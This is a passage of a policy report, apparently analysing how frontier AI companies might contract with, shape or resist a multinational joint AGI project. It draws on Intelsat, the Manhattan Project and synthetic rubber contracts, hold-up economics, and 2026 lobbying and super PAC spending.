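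Choosing the contractor, deploying a model, releasing its weights and passing the project's inventions to a company would all be major decisions, which would need two-thirds of the votes. Who controls these decisions could depend on whether the treaty counts companies' voteless shares in the total. Suppose companies bought the whole 23%. If their shares counted, the nine founders, with 67%, would only just reach two-thirds, and almost any of them could block a decision. If only the founders' shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 67, or 78%, and could decide alone. Forethought's summary would prevent this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty omits that condition. A company would want to know which version applied before it signed, because it could be answering to the United States alone or to all nine founders.

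The draft treaty's ban on frontier training outside the project is less absolute than the summary's. A company could still train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations if the project approved and could verify that the model was not learning to automate AI research. In 2024 Belfield projected that training the GPT-6 generation of models would take between 10<sup>27</sup> and 10<sup>28</sup> operations. On that estimate, the threshold would already apply to the companies' flagship products, unless the project raised it. If Anthropic won the contract, OpenAI would need permission from the project, its rival's client, to develop its next model.

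The partnership Belfield proposes would begin with a single model. The United States and its allies would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster with help from cloud companies and chip designers, and have AI companies train a model on it. If that worked, the governments would pay for a larger cluster, then decide every year or two whether to continue. His closest comparison is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and several allies. Those allies joined in three tiers, and the ones that paid more got more of the technology and earlier access. Belfield concedes that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns. He expects the United States to make the decisions in an AI partnership too. It would consult its allies, who could leave but would probably have no vote.

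Belfield expects Washington to prefer companies that take part willingly to unwilling ones. A takeover would be expensive and legally difficult, and the government has little recent experience of running large industries. A partnership that let the companies profit would avoid years of lawsuits and give the project their expertise. This argument is strongest for work that depends on researchers' judgment. It is weaker for chips and buildings, which are just as useful when their owner is reluctant.

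In the partnership's later stages, chip companies would sell their newest products to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project, while private developers waited for the previous generation. Belfield says this would not be a ban. But a company that stayed out could hardly compete at the frontier, so only the pilot would be truly voluntary.

### Intelsat and the company that ran it

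Both designs borrow from Intelsat, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) sets out the history. In 1960 AT&T, which ran most American telephone service and carried almost all of the country's international calls, told regulators that it planned a worldwide satellite system. Its satellites would have moved across the sky in medium orbits, which required expensive ground stations, and most of the traffic would have been between the United States and Europe. The US government wanted a system that also reached poor countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence.

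Congress disagreed about who should own such a system. Senator Estes Kefauver wanted public ownership and filibustered the bill, while Senator Robert Kerr wanted the telephone companies to take the lead, as Pelton (2025), a former COMSAT employee, recalls in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*. Congress compromised on a new private company with public duties. President Kennedy signed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962, according to NASA. The Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, was created on February 1, 1963, according to its anniversary booklet (COMSAT, 1978). Telephone and telegraph companies got half the shares and the public got the other half. Each group had six board seats, and the president appointed three more directors. The share sale raised $200 million.

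American officials first expected COMSAT to make a separate deal with each country. The Europeans instead negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organization. In August 1964 the parties concluded two agreements. Governments signed the first. The second, as Pelton explains, was for the operators the governments had designated, including Britain's post office, Italy's Telespazio, Japan's KDD and COMSAT. A joint AI project could copy this arrangement. If Anthropic or Google signed a second agreement in its own name, the partners would have a promise from the company itself.

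COMSAT had two jobs in Intelsat that were hard to reconcile. It owned the American share and cast the American votes, but it also managed the satellite system for all the members. It awarded the satellite contracts, many of which American firms were best placed to win. According to Pelton, COMSAT vice president John Johnson also chaired the committee that made Intelsat's main decisions. If Anthropic both represented the United States in a joint project and ran the project's laboratory, Japan would have similar reasons to wonder whose interests the managers were serving.

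Members' votes depended on their expected use of the system. The estimate included domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometers, such as those to Hawaii, which helped give the United States 60.1% of the votes. New members would dilute this share, but never below 50.5%. On fourteen kinds of important decision, COMSAT needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over some Europeans. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the requirement for budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

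Intelsat's first satellite, which COMSAT had ordered before the 1964 agreements, went into orbit in April 1965. By 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent. The Europeans had accepted American dominance partly because everyone had promised to renegotiate, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% however much the United States used the system, set up a procedure for members that wanted separate satellites, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat's own staff by 1979. Later, regional satellites and fiber-optic cables took much of the business, and the end of the Cold War removed Washington's original motive. The members privatized Intelsat in 2001.

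COMSAT is a poor match for today's frontier companies because Congress wrote its duties before it had any shareholders, staff or products. People who bought its stock knew that it would have to work with foreign governments, whereas Anthropic's investors bought into a company that sells Claude. AT&T is the better comparison, since it already existed and had plans of its own. The US government could work around AT&T because it owned every American rocket that could launch a satellite and had paid for much of the early technology. It also let telephone companies buy into COMSAT. In AI, by contrast, Forethought acknowledges that private companies now lead development and own almost all the chips.

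A new company like COMSAT could still be useful as the project's manager. COMSAT bought its satellites from Hughes Aircraft and others rather than building them. An AI equivalent could own the data centers and hire Anthropic or Google to train the models. But it would need enough experts of its own to judge their work, and AI companies already employ most such experts.

### Wartime contractors

In the Second World War the US government hired established companies for work that had no commercial market. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, needed a chemical company for the plutonium plants. DuPont took the work for its costs plus one dollar, and the government owned the plants throughout. DuPont's executives wanted to avoid being accused of war profiteering again, as they had been after the First World War, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan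 Project*. The company also offered the government all its patents from the work and promised to leave the bomb business when the war ended.

In 1950 DuPont accepted the same terms for the plant that would make material for hydrogen bombs. The government would pay every cost, including the salaries of DuPont's staff, and receive all patents and discoveries. By then General Electric was running the plutonium plant at Hanford. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont had collected its dollar from the first contract only the month before, because closing that contract had taken so long.

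DuPont gave up almost nothing by promising to leave the bomb business. It made its money from nylon, paint and other chemicals, and no private customer wanted plutonium. If Anthropic promised to leave frontier AI when the project ended, it would give up its only business.

The companies in the American synthetic rubber program did compete with one another. In late 1940 the government's main lending agency offered to pay up to 75% of the cost of building plants and to buy the rubber at a price each company would bid, but officials disliked the bids and scaled the plan down. According to American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*, they changed the terms in May 1941 so that the government would build and own the plants, lease them to companies for a dollar a year, pay the operating expenses and buy the rubber. In early 1942 Japan conquered most of the plantations that supplied American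 rubber, and a single tank needed a ton of it. The government financed nearly all of the 51 plants on the 1941 terms, and synthetic rubber output rose from 230 tons in 1941 to more than a million in 1945.

The companies had to share technology as well. In December 1941 the attorney general exempted them from antitrust law so they could pool their patents, and two months later the four largest signed a secret sharing agreement. They all used one recipe, which Standard Oil of New Jersey had obtained from the German chemical company IG Farben before the war. A joint AI project might start with a similar combination of public data centers, private operators and shared methods. But synthetic rubber was barely a business in America when the companies pooled their knowledge of it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would have to share the technology they make their money from.

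### What an AI contract would have to settle

The members would first have to decide how many companies to hire. One contractor would be easier to supervise and would have fewer chances to leak secrets, but the rubber program shows the risk of relying on one method. Its planners preferred to make butadiene, the main ingredient, from petroleum because that was much cheaper than using grain alcohol. In 1943 the petroleum plants fell far short of their targets, and alcohol plants, which made up a third of planned capacity, supplied 83% of the butadiene. Hiring two AI companies with different training methods would likewise give the project a fallback if one method fell short. If the companies had to exchange those methods, they would want antitrust protection, which a voluntary agreement under the DPA could provide.

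Exclusivity can also restrict a contractor's other work, so a company would ask which models it could still train for its own customers. If it could sell its existing models and develop smaller ones, it would lose less by joining, and the project could rely less on public money to keep the company solvent. But the more commercial work the contract allowed, the more often managers would have to choose whether to assign their best people to that work or to the project.

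Member states would find it especially difficult to agree on who should hold the weights. Belfield describes two ways to give them access to a finished model. Their citizens could use it over the internet while the weights stayed in one secure cluster in the United States. Alternatively, the project could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access to it. He compares the second method to a plant that ships enriched uranium to power stations under international inspection. Allies would prefer this method because the United States could not switch off their copies. The F-35 program suggests that the United States might refuse to share the weights. In 2009 the Pentagon confirmed that it would not give the aircraft's software source code to any partner, even Britain, which had contributed about $2 billion to development.

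A contract could make it easier for a company like Anthropic to join by treating its old and new models separately. Anthropic would keep Claude on its own terms, and the custody rules would apply only to models the project paid to train, so the company would lose nothing it had before signing. The separation might not last, because Anthropic would probably want to use Claude to write code and generate training data for the new model, and the members would want to know what that model had inherited from Claude.

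Ownership of discoveries raises a related problem. Under Forethought's draft, the project would own everything it developed, and a company could commercialize the results only after a major decision to allow it. The rubber program had a similar rule. Companies gave their patents without payment to a government agency, which shared them with every participant. Streb argues in *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?* that the companies responded by making small improvements and saving their better ideas until exclusive patent rights returned in 1955.

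Streb's evidence is a comparison with IG Farben, which kept its patents and developed several advanced kinds of rubber during the war. American companies quickly brought these to market after investigators found them in Germany, so they evidently had the skill to work on them earlier. The comparison doesn't prove that patent sharing held the American companies back, because IG Farben had invented the standard recipe and had a head start of several years. American Affairs is more positive about American research, noting that companies were selling ninety varieties of the standard rubber by 1953. But varieties of a known recipe are the sort of small improvement that Streb describes.

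The incentive to hold back would be stronger in AI, where companies often protect discoveries by keeping them secret. A researcher who found a better training method while working on the project could keep quiet about it until returning to the company a year later. Paying for each contribution would help. The project could let the company use whatever its own staff discovered, and pay it a royalty when another contractor used the same method. Someone would have to estimate what each method was worth, but even a payment based on a rough estimate would be better than none.

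Security rules could drive away or exclude some of those staff. According to Belfield, protection against foreign intelligence services might involve investigating researchers' finances, sex lives and drug use, requiring approval to attend a conference abroad, and making staff work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. Many government facilities also exclude people who are not citizens or who have close relatives in a rival state. A private American employer generally can't reject people for lacking citizenship unless the government requires it, so the contract or a law would have to impose a citizenship rule. Many of the leading researchers in American companies come from China or India, and a strict rule would exclude them.

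A rule that admitted only Americans would also defeat part of the purpose of a joint project, since Britain and Canada would be contributing people as well as money. Intelsat had trouble obtaining some technical information because US arms export rules restricted sharing it with foreigners. An AI contract would need a security clearance that every member accepted and an export license that covered foreign colleagues from the first day. The members might still disagree about individuals. Britain had cleared Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who gave the Soviet Union the most valuable secrets of the Manhattan Project.

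A dispute over limits on use has already ended Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. A joint project would have to satisfy several governments and at least one company. Forethought proposes that members decide the basic principles of a model's behavior by a two-thirds vote, and that no model be loyal to any one country or person. Anthropic might accept fewer restrictions of its own if the treaty banned mass surveillance, but it would then be relying on governments to obey the treaty. A company that wanted more certainty could ask for the right to withdraw its staff if an independent panel found a breach, though the Pentagon would probably see that right as another private veto.

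The members could either agree on a price in advance or reimburse the contractor's costs and add a fee. The rubber companies had their costs reimbursed. Streb calculates that if they had used cheap petroleum butadiene from the beginning, the cost of a pound of rubber would have barely fallen, from 14.2 cents in 1943 to 13.8 cents in 1949. IG Farben's main plant, which in effect sold at fixed prices, cut its costs by 36% in five years. Streb notes that nobody knows how much of the German saving came from forced labor, so the difference may not be due to the contracts alone.

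COMSAT paid its suppliers fixed prices. It could do this because Hughes had already flown a similar satellite and both sides could specify that the new one should carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel. No one can specify the next frontier model so exactly, or say how many failed experiments will precede it. An AI company would therefore insist on being reimbursed for its costs, at least for compute. The members could add bonuses for good results on tests that they kept secret until the end. They would also have to decide what happens to Anthropic's existing commitments, because it owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even if its researchers move to public data centers.

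AI differs most from the wartime programs in what happens when a contractor leaves. When DuPont left Hanford in 1946, General Electric took over a working plant and many of the people who ran it. The government sold the rubber plants to private companies in 1955. An AI contractor could leave behind the weights, code and records, and the contract could require it to train a successor for a year, but its best researchers might still leave with it. The company would also want the right to resume its own frontier training, and if members had banned such training by law, the contract could not restore that right.

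Member states need exit terms too. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program in 2019 for buying Russian air defense missiles. Turkey had invested more than $1 billion and made hundreds of the aircraft's parts, but it never received the jets. A partner in an AI project would want to know in advance whether expulsion meant losing its money, its access or both.

### Hold-up

Even a careful contract leaves gaps. Once one party has made an investment that is worth much less without a particular partner, the partner may be able to exploit those gaps to demand better terms, a problem economists call hold-up.

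Suppose, with invented numbers, that the members spend $300 billion on data centers and promise Anthropic $50 billion for a model they expect to be worth $500 billion to them. They expect to gain $150 billion. When the data centers are ready, Anthropic asks for more. OpenAI would do the work for $50 billion, but it would start late, and its model would be worth only $350 billion. Switching would leave the members with $300 billion after the fee. Anthropic can therefore raise its price to almost $200 billion before they would do better to switch. At that price, the members would lose nearly all of their expected gain.

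A second contractor would weaken the first one's bargaining position. If OpenAI had been working on the project from the beginning and could deliver a model worth $480 billion, Anthropic couldn't push its fee above $70 billion. The members could pay OpenAI another $30 billion to stay ready and still be $100 billion better off. Data centers that suit several companies' methods would help for the same reason. Payment in stages would also help, although it couldn't stop a company from slowing down before each payment.

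The company would be just as exposed once it had committed. For example, Anthropic might stop its own frontier training to join the project, and its commercial customers might move to Google's models over the next two years. If a new government then offered to renew the contract at half the fee, Anthropic couldn't easily return to its old business. If the member states had also banned frontier training outside the project, they would be the only lawful buyers of Anthropic's most valuable skill. Such a ban would protect the project from competition, but companies would therefore demand more money before joining.

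Courts offer companies some protection if the government breaks a contract. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favorable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for breaking its promise. Anthropic could similarly seek damages if Congress overrode its contract. But the damages would arrive years later, after its rivals had pulled ahead, and judges would struggle to estimate the profits from models Anthropic had never trained.

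Washington could also use its bargaining power to force worse terms on its allies later. Intelsat's members put off their hardest disagreements because they all expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would give the others more bargaining power when the agreement was renegotiated. Forethought notes that the American lead in AI may grow instead. Its later design would replace the first treaty with a permanent one within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. If the project had produced AGI by then and most of the data centers were under American control, Canada would have little to bargain with. Allies would do better to secure their copy of the weights, or their veto, while Washington still needed their money and chipmaking equipment.

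### What the government has already signed

Existing agreements between the US government and the frontier companies are far more modest. In mid-2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, the same maximum as Anthropic's. That is less than 1% of what Anthropic has promised to pay Google and Amazon in an average year, so losing a defense contract is a limited threat to a company of that size. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar. That price covered only a subscription, whereas DuPont had provided the expertise for a plutonium plant and given the government all the patents for the same amount.

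Intelligence agencies have closer access to the most capable models. According to The Cairo Review, reports emerged in June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, a model Anthropic had kept from general release, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The agency was using Anthropic's product, and the reports did not suggest that it had learned to build such a model itself.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission resembles a joint project more closely because it combines public and private assets. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. The following month, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. The government can offer these companies more than money because they want the laboratories' equipment and data. But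 the mission uses AI to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials, while the companies continue to develop their frontier models separately and own the results.

Testing agreements let officials study a model but not put it to use. Under the June 2026 executive order, companies can offer 30 days of early access, during which officials run classified tests and must keep the company's information confidential. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects such access whether or not the order requires it. Thirty days is long enough to measure how well a model finds software flaws, but officials wouldn't learn how to train the next one. Companies take part because of the confidentiality terms, which also make the test results harder to share.

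For a joint project, it matters whether Washington could pass any of this access on to Japan or Britain. A customer that buys an ordinary software license normally can't supply the product to anyone else. The Pentagon's standard contract rules allow more when the government and a company share the cost of developing noncommercial software. The Pentagon then usually receives "government purpose rights", which allow it to transfer the software to foreign governments. When a company develops a commercial product with its own money, the Pentagon gets only the license that other customers get. The frontier companies built Claude, GPT and Gemini with private money and sell them commercially, so the ordinary license is the likely starting point. Courts have not decided how these rules apply to model weights.

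Under the same rules, sharing would probably be much easier for a model that governments had helped to pay for. If a joint project funded a new training run, its contract could state from the start which countries would receive the model, and the company could set its price accordingly. A president who wanted to share the existing Claude would have to ask Anthropic for permission.

Companies have sometimes agreed to such requests. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Each institute got access through its own arrangement with each company, and the companies kept the weights.

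## How do the companies resist or shape government plans?

Letting officials test a model costs a company little. Absorption into a joint project could cost its owners a great deal, so they have reason to spend money preventing it. Suppose Congress took over a frontier company and paid the owners $300 billion less than they could have got by selling it. That is plausible for a company the size of Anthropic, because takings law doesn't require the government to pay the premium that a willing seller might demand. Lobbying that lowered the chance of this takeover by a tenth of a percentage point would save the owners an average of 0.001 × $300 billion, or $300 million. That is more than twice what Washington's lobbying firms earned from AI-related work in all of 2025, which was almost $130 million according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

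No single owner would gain the whole $300 million, though. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, so its share would be about $44 million, and it would get that even if Google paid for all the lobbying. Each owner therefore has a reason to let the others pay. The calculation also assumes that lobbying works. If a campaign instead annoyed voters and made a takeover a tenth of a percentage point more likely, the owners would lose $300 million on average, plus the cost of the campaign.

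### Who would lose from a joint project?

Investors mainly care about the price. If a government paid Amazon generously for its shares in Anthropic, Amazon would have little reason as a shareholder to object. Founders would be harder to satisfy, because compensation covers their shares but not their control over how the company develops AI. If they trusted the project, they might accept less than the market price to join it, but otherwise they might refuse any offer.

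Staff own shares too, but many also have strong views about the technology. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that some of the industry's critics work for the companies. Researchers who want AI development to slow down might welcome a joint project that their managers opposed.

A joint project would be an unusually reliable customer for Google and Amazon if it kept renting from them, but they could lose much of the income they were counting on if it moved the work to public data centers. Anthropic expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion for compute on top of its commitments of nearly $900 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Amazon's reported warning to officials about Fable 5 suggests that cloud companies' interests can also differ from those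 of the AI companies they serve.

Chip makers want as many buyers as possible. US export limits have cost Nvidia an estimated $50 billion in sales to China, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and the company raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million. OpenAI, one of Nvidia's largest customers, wants the US government to tighten those limits. Nvidia would welcome a joint project that ordered huge numbers of chips in advance, but it would lose other customers if frontier training were banned outside the project.

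### Federal lobbying

Companies must report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. The table combines first-quarter figures from Tech Oversight, a campaign group critical of the industry, with second-quarter figures from Issue One, which tracks money in politics.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |
| Alphabet | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
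| Microsoft | $2.6 million | $3.0 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.0 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

The six companies spent about $36 million on lobbying in six months. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives lower second-quarter figures for Google ($3.57 million) and Microsoft ($2.69 million), but both still spent much more than Anthropic and OpenAI. The biggest spenders have many businesses besides AI to protect. Meta's lobbyists, for example, also worked on privacy and children's online safety.

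The two specialist AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, spend less on lobbying, but their spending is growing quickly. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. OpenAI's spending nearly doubled to $2.22 million in the same half-year, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. In the third quarter, the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose another 22%, according to the Project On Government Oversight. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, again the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

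The companies' disclosed lobbying is mostly about regulation and government business. Anthropic listed export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards and Pentagon purchasing, while OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. Some of this lobbying was a response to recent government action. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline, and that quarter the company's lobbyists met officials from Commerce, the Treasury and the White House, according to Axios.

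### Money in the midterms

Much more money went into elections, mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Donors also funded state campaigns, and the committees returned some of the money or left it unspent.

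The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors. The network started in August 2025 with around $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election.

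Meta committed $65 million to four of its own super PACs, focusing on states that were considering AI laws or bans on new data centers. It then took back $25 million in July and August, according to a New York Times report cited in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). One of its groups spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor of California.

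Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, part of a network that supports stronger safeguards (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Some lawmakers suspect that the company wants rules that would hold back its competitors. That could be true even if Anthropic's safety concerns are sincere, because a company that already runs expensive safety tests loses less when the law requires them than a company that doesn't.

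The two networks fought hardest over New York's 12th district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Earle had earlier counted $10 million in spending by groups linked to Anthropic. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination did not go to an opponent of regulation.

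In November, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost, by Fortune's count. The crypto industry was campaigning at the same time and spent $170 million of the two industries' $250 million, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), written the day after the vote, reports that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then.

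Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, so a high overall win rate would be weak evidence of its influence. Some donors were already having doubts. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Brockman reportedly canceled a planned gift of $25 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the super PACs also changed tactics after a backlash in both parties.

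The defeats make it less likely that the companies could use campaign money to stop a popular measure. But money can influence politicians even when it doesn't win elections. White argues that the crypto committees have power in Congress largely because lawmakers fear their spending, and expects that fear to fade after the committees' losses. Lawmakers' fear of AI companies' spending will probably fade for the same reason.

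None of this shows that voters want a joint project. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), anger over data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress, and voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A joint project would also need huge data centers, and local communities might dislike them just as much if governments owned them.

### Arguments, lawsuits and concessions

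The companies often argue that strict regulation would slow American innovation and help China. OpenAI presents the American lead in compute as a matter of safety as well as economic strength. The Cairo Review criticizes Anthropic for arguing both that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that American companies should keep a decisive lead over China. It argues that stronger warnings about what AI could do to an enemy give China more reason to treat those companies as part of a national security program.

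This argument counts against a project that includes China, but it could support one among American allies, whose chips and money might extend the lead. The companies have another argument that applies to both kinds of project. The Cairo Review suggests that each new US government intervention makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who worry about losing access. A joint project that restricted who could use its models might drive customers away in the same way.

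Companies can also sue, as Anthropic did over its designation as a supply chain risk. In December 2025 xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing among other things that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. A company can benefit even from a lawsuit it loses if the case delays the transfer of a model until a newer one has replaced it.

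People who move between companies and government can give each side influence over the other. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that OpenAI hired a former Trump adviser to lead its global energy policy. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Sriram Krishnan went the other way, leaving Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. Governments need AI expertise, and would need much more of it to supervise a contract for a frontier model. But an official who hopes to work for OpenAI may be reluctant to bargain hard with it. These appointments show that the companies have access to officials, but they don't prove that this access changed any decision.

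The companies have more direct leverage because government agencies depend on their products, which makes them hard to exclude. Even Trump's ban on Claude came with a six-month phase-out. But the same dependence could eventually end a company's independence by giving the government a reason to take control. The Cairo Review expects that the government would demand guaranteed access and the power to override the company if frontier models became central to cyber operations, targeting or military logistics.

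Companies have also offered partial concessions. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to new models for security reviews (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

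Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it created no legal duties (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Altman's suggestion that each leading company give the public 5% of its shares would cost owners more, but it would leave the same people in control. The companies may make such offers partly because they worry about safety. The offers also let a president show that he has acted, without having to ask Congress for a law.

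### What the companies propose instead

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) goes further than the accord by proposing a binding federal law. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but could not block a release, and a company could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Large developers would also have to pay for a yearly independent audit and protect unreleased weights from theft. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

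Parts of this plan would make a joint project easier. Assessors certified by CAISI would regularly examine powerful models in internal use and measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors. If the US government shared the results, Japan could check whether an American president was offering the best model. OpenAI also wants compatible safety rules among democracies and legal certainty for competitors that exchange evaluation methods and incident reports. The "strategic compute capacity" it calls for could give the government computers that a joint project could use.

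Other parts could prevent a joint project. Companies would still decide when to release their models and cooperate with one another only on safety. They would keep their weights, staff and training methods. If the evaluations seemed to work, Congress might conclude that it didn't need to take part in development.

According to The Cairo Review, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, suggested that the United States use its lead in AI to build a global governance body that might include China, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities but doesn't own or run them. A similar body for AI could help enforce a ban on frontier training outside a joint project. It could also become a substitute for a joint project, if inspections of each other's companies made countries feel safe enough. Lehane's idea fits poorly with OpenAI's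 June plan, in which the company discusses cooperation among democracies and asks for tighter export controls, a policy aimed mainly at China.

Anthropic has put more emphasis on disclosure. In July 2025 it proposed a law that would make the largest developers publish their safety plans and describe how they test their models. That would give foreign governments useful information but no access to the models. In a 2024 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coalition of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, expand AI quickly and keep key resources from adversaries. This coalition could have much the same members as Forethought's project. Amodei did not propose that its members own or train models together, so Anthropic could support the coalition and still keep Claude to itself.

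OpenAI made the most direct promise of help in its April 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project with the same values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI was then a nonprofit without a commercial product. It has since taken well over $100 billion from investors, and it is unclear whether it would still keep the promise.

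Even if OpenAI did help a joint project under its charter, the help would come too late. The project would need experienced researchers to get close to AGI, but OpenAI would have no obligation to help until the project was already close. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the project shared its values, and a foreign government would have no obvious way to challenge that decision in court. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, so a government that wanted to rely on it should ask OpenAI to sign one at the start, with a commitment to provide staff by a certain date.

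### Would they oppose a joint project?

There is no documented lobbying by a frontier company for or against a joint project between governments. Lobbying reports list the issues a company raised but not the position it took, so a conversation about an international project could appear under a heading such as AI safety standards. More likely, the companies have had little reason to discuss one. The main AI bills in Congress would not create one. At an AI summit in India in February, the Trump administration promoted American exports and rejected global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A company that opposed a joint project could leave the matter to the president.

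In November 2025, Altman suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure and keep the profits, and he supported a national reserve of computing power. Together with his 5% proposal, this suggests that he accepts public ownership of computers and a small public share of the companies' gains, but not that he would accept government control of OpenAI.

At least one industry leader has supported something close to a joint project. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for a "CERN for AGI," an international research effort at the frontier of AI, and a monitoring body like the IAEA. His support does not commit Alphabet, but it shows that the industry has no single position.

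The claim that companies would resist a joint project is therefore an inference from their interests. The inference is fairly safe if the project would ban their frontier training or take their methods without full payment, but much less so if governments offered them something valuable in return.

The companies might want public money, among other things. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that most of the frontier companies sent representatives to the first official meeting on the Genesis Mission. Anthropic later disclosed lobbying on the mission's funding. It has so much compute to pay for that it might welcome governments covering some of the cost.

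AI companies might also value the antitrust protection that a joint project could bring. According to Gold, they raised antitrust with officials in the third quarter of 2026. Interest in such protection may have been one reason, but there are many other possible reasons, including worry about their own deals with larger technology companies.

A coordinated slowdown might even increase the companies' profits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI and Anthropic each earn $40 billion a year while both race to build better models. If both slowed down, they would spend less on training and earn $60 billion each. If only one slowed down, it would earn $10 billion and its rival $90 billion. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn $40 billion. A treaty binding both would leave each $20 billion a year better off, as long as Google and the Chinese companies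 couldn't take their customers. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in its June plan, warning that recursive self-improvement will increase competitive pressure and arguing that no single company should decide the pace of development.

A company that expected to win the race would be harder to persuade. If Anthropic believed that OpenAI was about to fall behind anyway, it would compare the $60 billion from a slowdown with the $90 billion it hoped to earn alone. Governments would then have to offer it at least $30 billion a year, or something it valued as much, to give it a financial reason to sign.

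## Have private owners stopped international sharing before?

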